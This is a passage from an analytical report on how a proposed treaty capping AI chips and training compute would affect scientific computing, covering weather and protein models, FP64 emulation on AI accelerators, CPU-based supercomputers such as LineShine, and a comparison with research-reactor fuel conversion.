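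Future weather models may need much more computing. ECMWF's tender includes two test models, and the larger has 1 billion parameters, about four times as many as the smaller. Suppose the 2024 AIFS was about the size of the smaller model, and ECMWF trained the larger one for as many steps as AIFS on the 9 km grid of the IFS, which has about 12 times as many points as a 31 km grid. If computing grows in proportion to both parameters and points, the run would take about 50 times as much as AIFS, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size would require approval but would be well below the level that is banned.

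The same calculation for a 4 km grid gives about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close. In practice ECMWF would probably use less compute, because nobody has decades of global weather data at 4 km. The suppliers testing the model have to generate their 4 km data from a much smaller file. A developer would more likely do most of the training on a coarse grid and finish on a fine one.

### Do learned forecasts reduce the need for chips?

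Learned forecasts take little computing power to run. If each member of the AIFS ensemble takes as long as the single forecast did in 2024, one A100 could produce a day's four runs, each with all 51 members out to 15 days, in about 13 hours. ECMWF would want more chips so that the forecasts arrived sooner, but it wouldn't need many. Training also takes few chips. The 32 chips that trained GraphCast are equivalent to about nine H100s, and they could train 13 such models in a year. A centre that relied entirely on learned models could manage with a smaller cluster than some university departments have.

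At present, however, AIFS, GraphCast and similar models cannot work without a physics model. They are trained on ERA5, which is produced by a physics model and an assimilation system, and each new forecast starts from an analysis that ECMWF makes in the same way. If ECMWF turned off the IFS to save computing, AIFS would have no analysis to start its forecasts from.

An upgrade in May 2026 showed this dependence. ECMWF improved how the IFS represents the ocean, sea ice and snow, which changed its analyses, and the existing versions of AIFS performed worse when they started from the new analyses. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* how ECMWF retrained AIFS with five months of trial data from the upgraded system. The retrained version did better than the old one on the new analyses. But when they compared each version with the analyses it started from,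 errors in Arctic surface temperature were up to 30 percent larger than before the upgrade. They expect more data from the new system to help.

This dependence may weaken. In November 2026 ECMWF began demonstrating real-time forecasts from AI-DOP, which predicts the weather directly from observations, without an analysis. WeatherNext 3 also takes in live satellite data. If such systems matched AIFS, a centre could do without much of its assimilation as well as its physics forecasts. But AI-DOP is still a demonstration, and no centre has given up its physics model.

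Weather centres have also tended to use computing savings to improve their forecasts. When MeteoSwiss adopted GPUs, it introduced finer grids and an ensemble that together took 40 times as much computing as its old forecasts, according to *Operational numerical weather prediction on a GPU-accelerated cluster supercomputer*. AI forecasts take little computing, which could lead centres to do the same again. Reto Knutti, a climate physicist at ETH Zurich, suggests running them every few minutes to catch dangerous weather early (The Straits Times' *Researchers eye AI revolution in natural disaster forecasts*). NOAA's best ensemble adds 31 AI forecasts to its existing physics ensemble, so by NOAA's figures it needs 9 percent more computing than before. ECMWF says it needs more computing for physics models, larger ensembles and AI (ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading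 weather forecasts*), though it has an interest in saying so because it is asking governments to pay for its next machine.

How much a production cap affects a weather centre depends more on the kind of chip the centre uses than on its total amount of computing. ECMWF and the Met Office run their main physics forecasts on CPUs, which a cap on accelerators might not touch. Learned models need accelerators, so a centre that adopts them becomes more exposed to a cap even if it uses less computing overall. Centres also use some accelerators they don't own. ECMWF used time on shared European supercomputers in Italy and Barcelona to train AIFS, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The US National Weather Service is moving its supercomputing to Google Cloud, partly so that it can shift between physics and AI models as the technology develops, according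 to FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*. A cap that reserved chips only for government-owned machines would reserve none for that service.

The reserve could be small. MeteoSwiss's two clusters have at most 392 A100s, or about 124 H100-equivalents. If each of the world's roughly 190 national weather services had as many, the total would be about 24,000 H100-equivalents, the size of JUPITER. The world's factories now produce that much in about eight hours. ECMWF and a few of the largest services would need more than MeteoSwiss, and many small ones would need far less. The estimate is crude, but even ten times as many chips would be about 1 percent of a year's output.

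### Materials and proteins

Materials science relies more heavily on simulation, and its largest jobs take far more computation than a weather forecast. To predict how an alloy will bend or crack, researchers solve quantum-mechanical equations for its electrons, and the computation required grows steeply with the number of atoms. A team led from the University of Michigan won the 2023 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing, for simulations of magnesium alloys on Frontier. They used about 32,000 of its 38,000 accelerators and sustained around 6.6 × 10^17 double-precision operations a second. At that speed, Frontier would do 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in an hour and pass 10^24 in less than 18 days. Such a run would still fall outside the MIRI draft's training limits because it is a simulation.

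A shortage of accelerators would hurt scientific computing, and running programs for longer could not always make up for it. A weather service with half as many chips can run half as many ensemble members. A large materials simulation has to fit in the machine's memory, so researchers with a machine half the size may have to simulate a smaller piece of metal, perhaps one too small to contain the defect they want to study.

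The largest computing jobs in protein science are training runs. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and simulating the folding atom by atom is extremely slow. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, instead predicts the final shape from the amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which comes to 7 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at peak speed. That is less than any of the three weather models used, also assuming peak speed, and below the MIRI draft's approval threshold.

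Later protein models are much larger. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, which was trained on billions of protein sequences, much as a chatbot is trained on text, and can generate new proteins. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about 50 times GraphCast's upper limit and just over the MIRI draft's threshold for banning a training run. Under that draft, the developers of a successor of the same size would need an exemption before starting, however many chips they had.

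## Can AI chips do double-precision science by emulation?

AI chips can emulate double precision by combining many low-precision operations into one high-precision result. This works well for multiplying large, dense matrices, and some materials codes already run faster with it. Most simulation codes spend their time on other operations, and the evidence that emulation works well for those is much weaker. Chipmakers have begun to remove double-precision circuits from their AI chips. If emulation can replace those circuits, laboratories will want the same chips as AI companies.

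### Double precision on recent chips

Simulations use double precision partly because rounding errors build up over many steps, and partly because subtracting nearly equal numbers loses digits. To calculate the energy a reaction releases, a chemist may have to subtract two large energies that agree in their first eight digits. A 32-bit number keeps only about seven digits, so the difference would disappear. Double precision keeps about 16, so about eight useful digits would remain. Some codes need less precision. ECMWF runs its daily weather forecasts in 32-bit arithmetic, according to Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*.

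The table gives the peak native speeds of recent accelerators, meaning the speeds of circuits that do the arithmetic directly. The figures for the A100, H100 and B200 come from *Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025), and those for the B300 come from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026). Nvidia publishes the figures for Rubin. Those for the MI355X come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), a study by AMD engineers Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues.

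| Accelerator | Native FP64 (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit (trillion operations/s) | 8-bit operations per FP64 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 19.5 | 624 | 32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 113 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 5,000 | 64 |

The H100's double-precision speed is 67 trillion FLOP/s in matrix multiplication but 34 trillion in other work, which is about level with Rubin, released four years later. Nvidia gave up nearly all of the B300's double-precision speed to make room for 4-bit circuits.

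AMD has split its next generation of accelerators into two lines. The MI455X, for AI, has only 5 trillion FLOP/s of native FP64. AMD projects 288 trillion for the MI430X, which it designed for science and for governments' own AI projects. It expects to sell the MI430X in 2027, and Oak Ridge's Discovery and two European supercomputers, Alice Recoque and Herder, will use it.

Nvidia's scientific product, the Vera Rubin NVL4, groups four of the same Rubin chips used in its AI racks. NVIDIA (2026) advertises 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s of native FP64 for a rack of 144 chips, which is the same rate per chip as in the table. Doudna, Germany's Blue Lion and new machines at Los Alamos will all use Rubin. Laboratories have therefore ordered both machines that rely on emulation for fast double precision and machines that do not.

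### Splitting numbers into slices

To compute each entry in a matrix product, a computer multiplies the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adds up the results. The Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and others published in 2012, splits every number into slices short enough for low-precision circuits to multiply exactly.

Suppose the row is (47, 82), the column is (36, 59), and the hardware can multiply only single digits. The correct answer is 47 × 36 + 82 × 59 = 6,530. Splitting each number into tens and units gives four smaller problems:

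- tens by tens: 4 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 52, worth 5,200
- tens by units: 4 × 6 + 8 × 9 = 96, worth 960
- units by tens: 7 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 31, worth 310
- units by units: 7 × 6 + 2 × 9 = 60, worth 60

These add up to 6,530. Leaving out the last one gives 6,470, which is within 1 percent of the full sum, so a user who needs only two digits could skip it.

The full scheme does this to whole matrices. It splits A into A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₖ, with the leading digits in A₁, splits B in the same way, and computes

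AB ≈ the sum of AᵢBⱼ over all pairs with i + j ≤ k + 1

The pairs the formula leaves out affect only digits beyond those the user wants to keep. With k slices, it keeps k(k + 1)/2 of the k² possible pairs. Four slices need 10 matrix multiplications and eight need 36, so doubling the number of slices nearly quadruples the work.

On AI chips the slices are usually 8-bit integers (INT8), which hold seven bits of the original number plus a sign. The chip adds up their products in 32 bits, so the sums are exact for rows of up to about 130,000 numbers. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so eight slices, which hold 56 bits, are enough if all the numbers in a row are of similar size.

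Entries in the same row or column of a matrix often aren't close in size. Before slicing, the scheme multiplies each row of A and each column of B by a power of two to put its entries on a common scale, and it reverses the scaling at the end. A small number in the same row as a large one then starts with a string of zeros, so its last digits may not fit in the slices. Adding more slices recovers them. The survey *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) puts the usual requirement at 8 to 11 slices, or 36 to 66 multiplications.

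### Using remainders instead

Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura's second scheme needs far fewer multiplications. It replaces each number with its remainders after division by several small integers, called moduli. The same example works with 7, 9, 10 and 11:

| Modulus | Remainders of 47 and 82 | Remainders of 36 and 59 | Multiply and add | Remainder of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5, 5 | 1, 3 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 6 |
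| 9 | 2, 1 | 0, 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 7, 2 | 6, 9 | 42 + 18 = 60 | 0 |
| 11 | 3, 5 | 3, 4 | 9 + 20 = 29 | 7 |

No two of the four moduli share a factor other than 1, and their product is 6,930. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one whole number from 0 to 6,929 leaves the remainders 6, 5, 0 and 7, and that number is 6,530.

Every remainder in the table is a single digit, and each modulus takes one multiplication of the whole matrix. The total here is four multiplications, the same as with slices. With longer numbers, an extra modulus still adds one multiplication, while going from k slices to k + 1 adds k + 1. The work grows in proportion to the number of moduli, as *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026) explains.

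The number of moduli depends on how large the answer can be. Multiplying two 53-bit integers gives up to 106 bits. Adding 4,096 such products takes another 12 bits, and allowing for negative answers takes one more. The product of the moduli must therefore exceed 2^119. Each remainder must fit in eight bits, so no modulus can exceed 256. Sixteen suitable moduli multiply to about 2^125, which is enough. The survey gives a range of 15 to 19 moduli for double precision.

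Both schemes have since moved to other low-precision formats. The B300 and Rubin have much slower INT8 circuits than the B200, so *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapts the second scheme to 8-bit floating point (FP8). This takes more multiplications than INT8 does, 37 for a full double-precision result by Matsuoka's count. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the idea to 4-bit circuits. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) replaces the remaining FP64 steps with software, so even a chip with no double-precision circuits could perform double-precision matrix multiplication.

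### How fast is it?

The B200 makes a convenient example. Its INT8 circuits do 4,500 trillion operations a second, and the second scheme with 16 moduli uses 16 of those operations for each double-precision one:

4,500 trillion ÷ 16 ≈ 281 trillion FLOP/s

That is seven times the chip's native 40 trillion. The first scheme with eight slices would reach at most 125 trillion.

Real speeds are lower because the chip also has to compute the remainders and reassemble the answer. Doubling a matrix's width quadruples this extra work but increases the multiplication work eightfold, so emulation is worthwhile only for big matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured the second scheme on three chips, using 16 INT8 moduli on the MI355X and B200 and 12 FP8 moduli on the GB300, which pairs B300 chips with a central processor. Speeds are in trillion FLOP/s.

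| Chip | Matrix width | Native | Emulated | Emulated ÷ native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 1,024 | 38 | 6.7 | 0.17 |
| MI355X | 32,768 | 66 | 134 | 2.0 |
| B200 | 1,024 | 27 | 7.7 | 0.29 |
| B200 | 32,768 | 36 | 127 | 3.5 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| GB300 | 32,768 | 1.10 | 74 | 67 |

The GB300 has almost no FP64 hardware, so its 67-fold speedup mostly reflects how slow its native circuits are. Still, on the largest matrices it emulates double precision at twice the B200's native speed. The H100 generation has much less to gain. Ozaki and colleagues measured 57 to 80 trillion FLOP/s by emulation on a GH200, whose native circuits reached 62 trillion.

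Nvidia's early specifications for Rubin listed 200 trillion FLOP/s of emulated FP64 matrix multiplication, according to Wccftech. Matsuoka calculates a ceiling of 473 trillion and suspects that the overhead of preparing the inputs explains much of the gap.

Emulation may also save energy. *Error Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Emulation Using Ozaki-II Scheme* (2026), by the second scheme's inventors, reports that the scheme beat native routines in both speed and power efficiency on a variety of GPUs. Those tests covered only matrix multiplication, so someone would have to measure the energy use of a complete simulation to find out whether a laboratory's electricity bill would fall.

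### Is the answer accurate?

On well-behaved matrices, emulation is as accurate as native arithmetic and more consistent across chips. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10^17, where a higher number means more sensitivity to small errors. With enough moduli, the emulated results stayed close to the native ones across this range. The emulated results were also identical to the last bit on all three chips, whereas native results differed slightly from chip to chip when the condition number was high.

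They then made the emulation fail by multiplying each column of A by a random power of two and dividing the matching row of B by the same amount. This leaves the exact product unchanged, and native FP64 gave the same answer as before. The emulated answer grew steadily worse as the range of the powers widened, until even its overall size was wrong. This happens because the scheme uses a common scale for each row, so it discards the last digits of tiny numbers in A. Those numbers can matter as much as any others when multiplied by huge numbers in B.

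Since October 2025, Nvidia's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, has offered FP64 emulation by the first scheme. The library inspects each pair of matrices, works out how many bits they need, and uses the native FP64 circuits if emulation would be slower or unsafe. Scientists don't have to rewrite their programs. The native circuits are a good fallback on a B200, but on a B300 they run at only 1.3 trillion FLOP/s.

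### Results on whole applications

The best published result is for Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials code that predicts how electrons behave in a solid. Nvidia reports that the whole program ran 1.5 times as fast with emulation on its default setting. Cutting the precision to 39 bits made it nearly three times as fast, and the results still agreed to 12 digits. Nvidia ran the test on an RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card with very little native FP64, so the gain on a B200 would probably be smaller. BerkeleyGW, another materials code, also ran faster, with errors well within the accepted tolerance of one part in 10^10.

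Nvidia's weather example used 16-bit circuits to emulate 32-bit arithmetic, so it is not evidence about double precision. The technique could still help a weather centre, since it sped up the matrix multiplications in ecTrans, a library that the IFS uses, by a factor of 2.4. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports gains of up to three times from the same technique on Nvidia's GB200.

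*Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) tested emulated FP64 on the GB200 for a discontinuous Galerkin operator, a method for solving equations such as those of fluid flow. Only the first scheme with a fixed number of slices was accurate enough. The inaccurate settings had errors at least a trillion times too large, and the accurate ones took too much computation to be worthwhile for matrices of the shapes this code uses. The paper does not extend this conclusion to other codes.

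For arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, programmers can also store each number as a pair of 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Emulation and Mixed Precision in cuEST* describes a quantum-chemistry library that does this on chips with slow FP64. The pairs keep about 47 significant bits, six fewer than true double precision.

### Codes that wait for memory

Most simulations do little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. A program working with a sparse matrix, where nearly all the entries are zero, may multiply each number it fetches only once and add the result to a total. Faster arithmetic, native or emulated, doesn't speed up such a program while it is waiting for data from memory.

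Two benchmarks show how large the effect is. HPL mostly multiplies dense matrices, while HPCG solves a sparse set of equations. China's LineShine, which has no accelerators, achieves 2,198 petaFLOP/s on HPL (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) but only 22 on HPCG, or about 1 percent as much, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). In IT-Online's list of June scores, the HPCG score is also about 1 percent of the HPL score for El Capitan and Frontier, 0.6 percent for Aurora, and 3.6 percent for Japan's older Fugaku.

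On the newest chips, slow FP64 can limit even scientific codes that were previously limited by memory. Some people conclude that scientists can do without fast FP64 because memory limits their codes anyway, but this was reasonable only when chips had FP64 speed to spare. Matsuoka gives the example of a stencil, a calculation that updates each point of a grid from its neighbours and does about half an operation for each byte it reads. The B300's memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, enough for 4 trillion FLOP/s, but its native FP64 circuits can do only 1.3 trillion, so the stencil would run at about a third of the speed that the memory allows.

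Świrydowicz and colleagues did the same calculation for 131 pieces of code from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks. On the MI355X, most are limited by memory. They project that FP64 arithmetic would limit about 50 on Rubin and roughly 100 on the MI455X. Emulation would help few of these, because matrix multiplication isn't the main computation in ten of the 11 programs.

Emulation also takes up memory. Two matrices 40,960 wide and their product fill about 37.5 gigabytes, and emulation with 16 moduli raised that to about 120 gigabytes. The B200 ran out of memory at this size. Materials simulations that already fill a machine's memory have no room for the extra data.

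### Should chipmakers keep native FP64?

Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, thinks most of these obstacles are temporary. He proposes doing the conversions inside the chip, without sending intermediate results to memory. The low-precision circuits, which would otherwise sit idle, could then do the arithmetic for memory-limited codes as well. In his model, every workload he studied would run at least as fast on the newest chips as on an H100 if programmers could make the conversions efficient enough.

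He concedes two important exceptions for now. Sparse matrix–vector multiplication, a large part of the HPCG benchmark, would still need native circuits, because converting each number takes longer than using it. On the B300, the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many fluid and materials codes rely on, would take about five to seven times as long as it would if memory speed were the only limit. He proposes changes to future chips that would fix both problems. His figures are projections, and he promises measurements in a later part of the work.

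Świrydowicz and colleagues want chipmakers to keep native FP64. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing. I would be wary of that number because they work for AMD, which is about to sell the MI430X, and because it is based on a count of programs (one in 11) rather than on computing time. Their list also leaves out Quantum Espresso and BerkeleyGW, the two codes where Nvidia found gains. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and it published the results for codes that suit its method.

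Nvidia and AMD disagree less than their marketing suggests. Dan Ernst of Nvidia says that emulation is at least as accurate as FP64 matrix hardware, according to Dataconomy, and AMD's measurements on ordinary matrices support this. Nicholas Malaya, an AMD engineer, doubts that success on benchmarks will carry over to physical simulations. He told reporters that he would be persuaded if two versions of a program gave the same answer and the emulated one ran faster, and he suggested that the field assemble a set of applications to test (TechBriefly, 2026). Nobody has yet published such a test across a laboratory's normal workload.

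### What would this mean for a cap?

If emulation comes to cover most scientific codes, laboratories won't need separate chips and will compete directly with AI companies for the same Rubins or B300s. Officials also won't be able to leave chips with little or no FP64 out of a scientific reserve on the grounds that they are useless to science. A university, for example, will have a good reason to request B300s to run Quantum Espresso. A rule that disabled low-precision arithmetic on exempt machines to prevent AI training would also disable emulation.

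The unit a treaty uses to count chips would then matter a great deal. Suppose Jülich had to replace JUPITER without exceeding its present 24,000 H100-equivalents. A Rubin counts as about four H100s at 16 bits, so Jülich could have around 5,900 Rubins. Their native double-precision peak would be 0.2 exaFLOP/s, compared with 1.6 for JUPITER's chips in matrix multiplication and 0.8 in other work. Emulation, at Nvidia's figure of 200 trillion FLOP/s per chip, would raise the new machine's peak to 1.2 exaFLOP/s, but only on large, dense matrices. The new machine would therefore have a lower double-precision peak than JUPITER in both kinds of work, although the speed of codes limited by memory would depend on the new chips' bandwidth instead.

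The MI430X would do much better under the same limit. AMD gives its 4-bit speed as 9,200 trillion FLOP/s. If its 16-bit speed is a quarter of that, as on the B200, each chip would count as 2.3 H100s. Jülich could then have about 10,000 of them, with a native FP64 peak of 3 exaFLOP/s. A cap in H100-equivalents would therefore encourage laboratories to choose chips with native FP64, while a cap on the number of chips would give them less reason to avoid Rubin.

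Even with the MI430X, scientists would still have to compete with AI companies for parts. Each one has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, the fast memory that AI accelerators also use. That is 50% more than a Rubin has.

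## Could scientific machines be converted to hardware unsuited to AI training?

Laboratories could run much of their science on processors that train AI models slowly. The world's top-ranked supercomputer already has no separate accelerators, but it could still pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Converting laboratories to such hardware would slow a forbidden training run, but only fairly small machines would become too slow to finish one. As a precedent, the United States has spent nearly fifty years persuading research reactor operators to give up weapons-grade fuel.

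### How research reactors changed their fuel

A research reactor supplies neutrons for experiments and medical isotope production. The neutrons come from splitting uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and designers who wanted intense neutron beams from a small core chose fuel enriched to 90 percent or more. That fuel is also good material for a bomb. By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union had exported highly enriched fuel to dozens of countries.

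Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is classed as highly enriched (HEU), and anything below that as low-enriched (LEU). A bomb made from LEU would need hundreds of kilograms of uranium, too much for a practical weapon. In 1978 the US Department of Energy therefore began a programme, led by Argonne National Laboratory, to convert research reactors from HEU to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent.

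The difficulty was keeping enough uranium-235 in the core. A fuel plate with 1 gram of uranium per cubic centimetre, enriched to 93 percent, contains 0.93 grams of uranium-235 per cubic centimetre. At 19.75 percent enrichment, it would need 4.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre to contain as much, and in practice a little more, because uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons. Argonne and its partners developed a uranium-silicon fuel that could hold 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre, and American regulators approved it in 1988. Many reactors could then switch without changing the shape of their fuel plates or losing much performance.

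Congress added an incentive to convert in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The United States could export HEU for a research reactor only if no suitable LEU fuel existed, the operator promised to switch once one became available, and the US government was actively developing one. To count as suitable, a fuel had to permit the large majority of the reactor's experiments without a large percentage increase in operating costs, so an operator couldn't refuse a new fuel over a small loss of performance.

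By the early 2020s, the US National Nuclear Security Administration had counted more than 100 reactors and isotope plants that had converted or shut down, and most had converted.

### The reactors that could not switch

Silicide fuel was not dense enough for the most powerful reactors. A compact core that holds 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, enriched to 93 percent, needs about 8 grams at 19.75 percent. The five American reactors in this group are the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, and those at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. European reactors in Grenoble, Munich and Mol, in Belgium, have had similar problems.

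Researchers turned to alloys of uranium and molybdenum, which can hold about 15 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. Early versions swelled badly under irradiation, and developing better ones has taken decades. Even with the new fuel, some reactors would have to run at higher power to give experimenters as many neutrons. MIT's would go from 6 to 7 megawatts and Missouri's from 10 to 12.

In *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a review of the programme, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found 74 civilian research reactors that still used HEU or planned to. Eight were in the United States and more than 40 percent were in Russia, where conversion was not a high priority. The Academies recommended that high-performance reactors use fuel of 45 percent enrichment or less until suitable LEU fuel was available. On the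 schedule at the time, the last American reactor would convert in about 2035, some 57 years after the programme began.

### A leading supercomputer without GPUs

The nearest counterpart in computing is LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, though its designers did not set out to make AI training difficult. It entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2026 and still ranked first in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*, China has built several machines of this kind largely because American export controls keep it from buying enough GPUs.

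LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors. An LX2 has 304 general-purpose cores, but every core contains a matrix unit, which multiplies small blocks of numbers much as the circuits in an AI chip do. Each processor also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 list, says the design builds matrix acceleration into the CPU instead of attaching GPUs. The machine reportedly supports AI training and inference as well as simulation (Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*).

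The LX2 draws about as much power as an H100 and is nearly as fast in double precision, but only a quarter as fast in 16-bit precision.

| | LX2 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 matrix arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 60 | 67 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 241 | 989 |
| High-bandwidth memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 80 |
| Speed of that memory (trillion bytes/s) | 4 | 3.35 |
| Power (watts) | 690 | 700 |

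The LX2 does 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers alone would explain roughly that gain, since a register that holds eight 64-bit numbers can hold thirty-two 16-bit ones. AI chips gain far more because their makers add circuits that do only low-precision work.

The difference shows up in HPL-MxP, a benchmark that solves the same kind of problem as HPL but does most of the arithmetic in low precision and then corrects the answer. LineShine scores 2.198 exaFLOP/s on HPL and 7.92 on HPL-MxP, 3.6 times as high. El Capitan is slower on HPL but reaches 16.7 on HPL-MxP, 9.2 times its HPL score, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*.

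LineShine's 16-bit peak of about 11 exaFLOP/s equals that of roughly 11,000 H100s. This is the same as Switzerland's Alps and a quarter of El Capitan's peak, but still nearly 700 times the MIRI draft's threshold for a covered cluster. It is unclear from the draft whether LX2s would count as AI chips.

The label "CPU-only" is also unclear. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating reactor steel, classifies China's Tianhe-3 as a CPU-based machine, although each of its processors contains 1,536 accelerator cores. If a cap covered only separate accelerators, chipmakers could avoid it by moving the same circuits into the CPU.

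### Science on CPUs alone

Simulation codes run well on machines like these, especially codes that spend most of their time waiting for memory. On HPCG, the sparse-matrix benchmark, TOP500 ranks LineShine first, El Capitan second and Japan's Fugaku third. Fugaku, which dates from 2020, has no GPUs either. Its HPL score is a quarter of El Capitan's, but its HPCG score is 92 percent of El Capitan's. Fugaku's 16-bit peak is 2.1 exaFLOP/s, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), so it counts as only about 2,100 H100s.

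Scientists have already used LineShine for some very large simulations. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) describes quantum-mechanical calculations of how electrons behave in materials. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulated brain with 100 trillion synapses. By Dongarra's figures, the brain simulation sustained 24 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 nodes, about 1 percent of their double-precision peak, so a chip with faster arithmetic would probably have helped little.

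Dongarra also reports that a global model of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice with a 1 km grid simulates about a year of climate per day of computing. These are the developers' own results, and the report does not compare them with results from the same programs on a GPU machine. Even so, they make it hard to argue that leading simulation work needs GPUs.

Moving existing programs would be expensive, however. American and European laboratories have spent years rewriting theirs for GPUs and would have to adapt many of them again.

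### Training a language model on Fugaku

Researchers have trained AI on CPUs even though CPUs are slow at it. In 2024 a Japanese group that included Fujitsu, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and RIKEN, which runs Fugaku, released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 380 billion tokens, or pieces of text, using 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 CPUs.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

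6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is three times the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval and 3 percent of the level it would ban. The group used less than a tenth of the machine.

The work took a lot of programming because the standard AI software assumes GPUs. The group adapted it to Fugaku's processors and made the matrix multiplications about six times as fast. Without that kind of effort, training on CPUs can be extremely inefficient. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier cosmology model that ran on 16,384 of Fugaku's processors at about 2 percent of their peak speed.

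### How long would a large run take on LineShine?

Zhang and colleagues provide the best measurement of AI training on LineShine. They trained a model with 6.3 billion parameters to reconstruct satellite images from heavily compressed data. Using 20,480 nodes, they sustained 1.54 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 15.7 percent of the theoretical peak.

Memory is one reason for the low efficiency. Each group of 38 cores has only 4 gigabytes of HBM, so most of the model has to stay in slower memory. A core can read the HBM next to it at 450 gigabytes a second, but reading from the other processor in the node is ten times slower. The processor maker's standard software library was also inefficient, taking 51 seconds for one training step on a single node. Zhang and colleagues cut that to 5 seconds by rewriting the matrix routines, placing data more carefully and overlapping communication with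 calculation.

The table shows how long two training runs would take at various speeds. Outside estimates put the biggest runs of 2025 at about the size of the larger one, 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Speed | ExaFLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, mixed-precision benchmark | 16.7 | 17 hours | 11 months |
| LineShine, mixed-precision benchmark | 7.92 | 35 hours | 2 years |
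| LineShine, double-precision benchmark | 2.20 | 5.3 days | 7.2 years |
| LineShine, measured AI training | 1.54 | 7.5 days | 10.3 years |

The last row is the most realistic, but it may still be optimistic for a long run. Zhang and colleagues timed only 20 training steps and averaged the last ten, so their figure leaves out the breakdowns and restarts that interrupt a run lasting months. A large language model would also behave differently from their image model. But better software could raise the speed, as it did on the single node.

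An AI company with 100,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak would finish a training run on the scale of 2025's largest in about five months, while LineShine would need ten years. But the MIRI draft is meant to last for decades if necessary, so even a ten-year run could finish while it is in force. A government with four such machines could split the work between them and finish in under three years, if it could connect them well enough. Better training methods could also reduce the operations needed to reach the same level of ability.

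Conversion hardly helps at the lower threshold. LineShine could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in 7.5 days, and a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs approval, in less than two hours. Removing the low-precision circuits, which would also rule out emulation, would not solve the problem. Training in double precision is wasteful, but an exascale machine running at its full double-precision speed would still reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days.

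Conversion works better for smaller machines. About 420 LineShine nodes have a double-precision peak of 51 petaFLOP/s, enough for a sizable university or weather-service computer, and would take a year to reach 10^24 FLOP at the efficiency that Zhang and colleagues measured. About 760 H100s have the same double-precision peak but could get there in under six weeks at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed. An inspector would therefore have nine times as long to notice the run on the converted machine.

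### Comparing chips with reactor fuel

The parts of a reactor conversion have rough counterparts in computing.

| Research reactors | Scientific computers |
|---|---|
| Enrichment | 16-bit speed divided by double-precision speed |
| Denser fuel | Chips with more native double precision and faster memory |
| Fewer neutrons for experiments | Slower training of scientific AI models |
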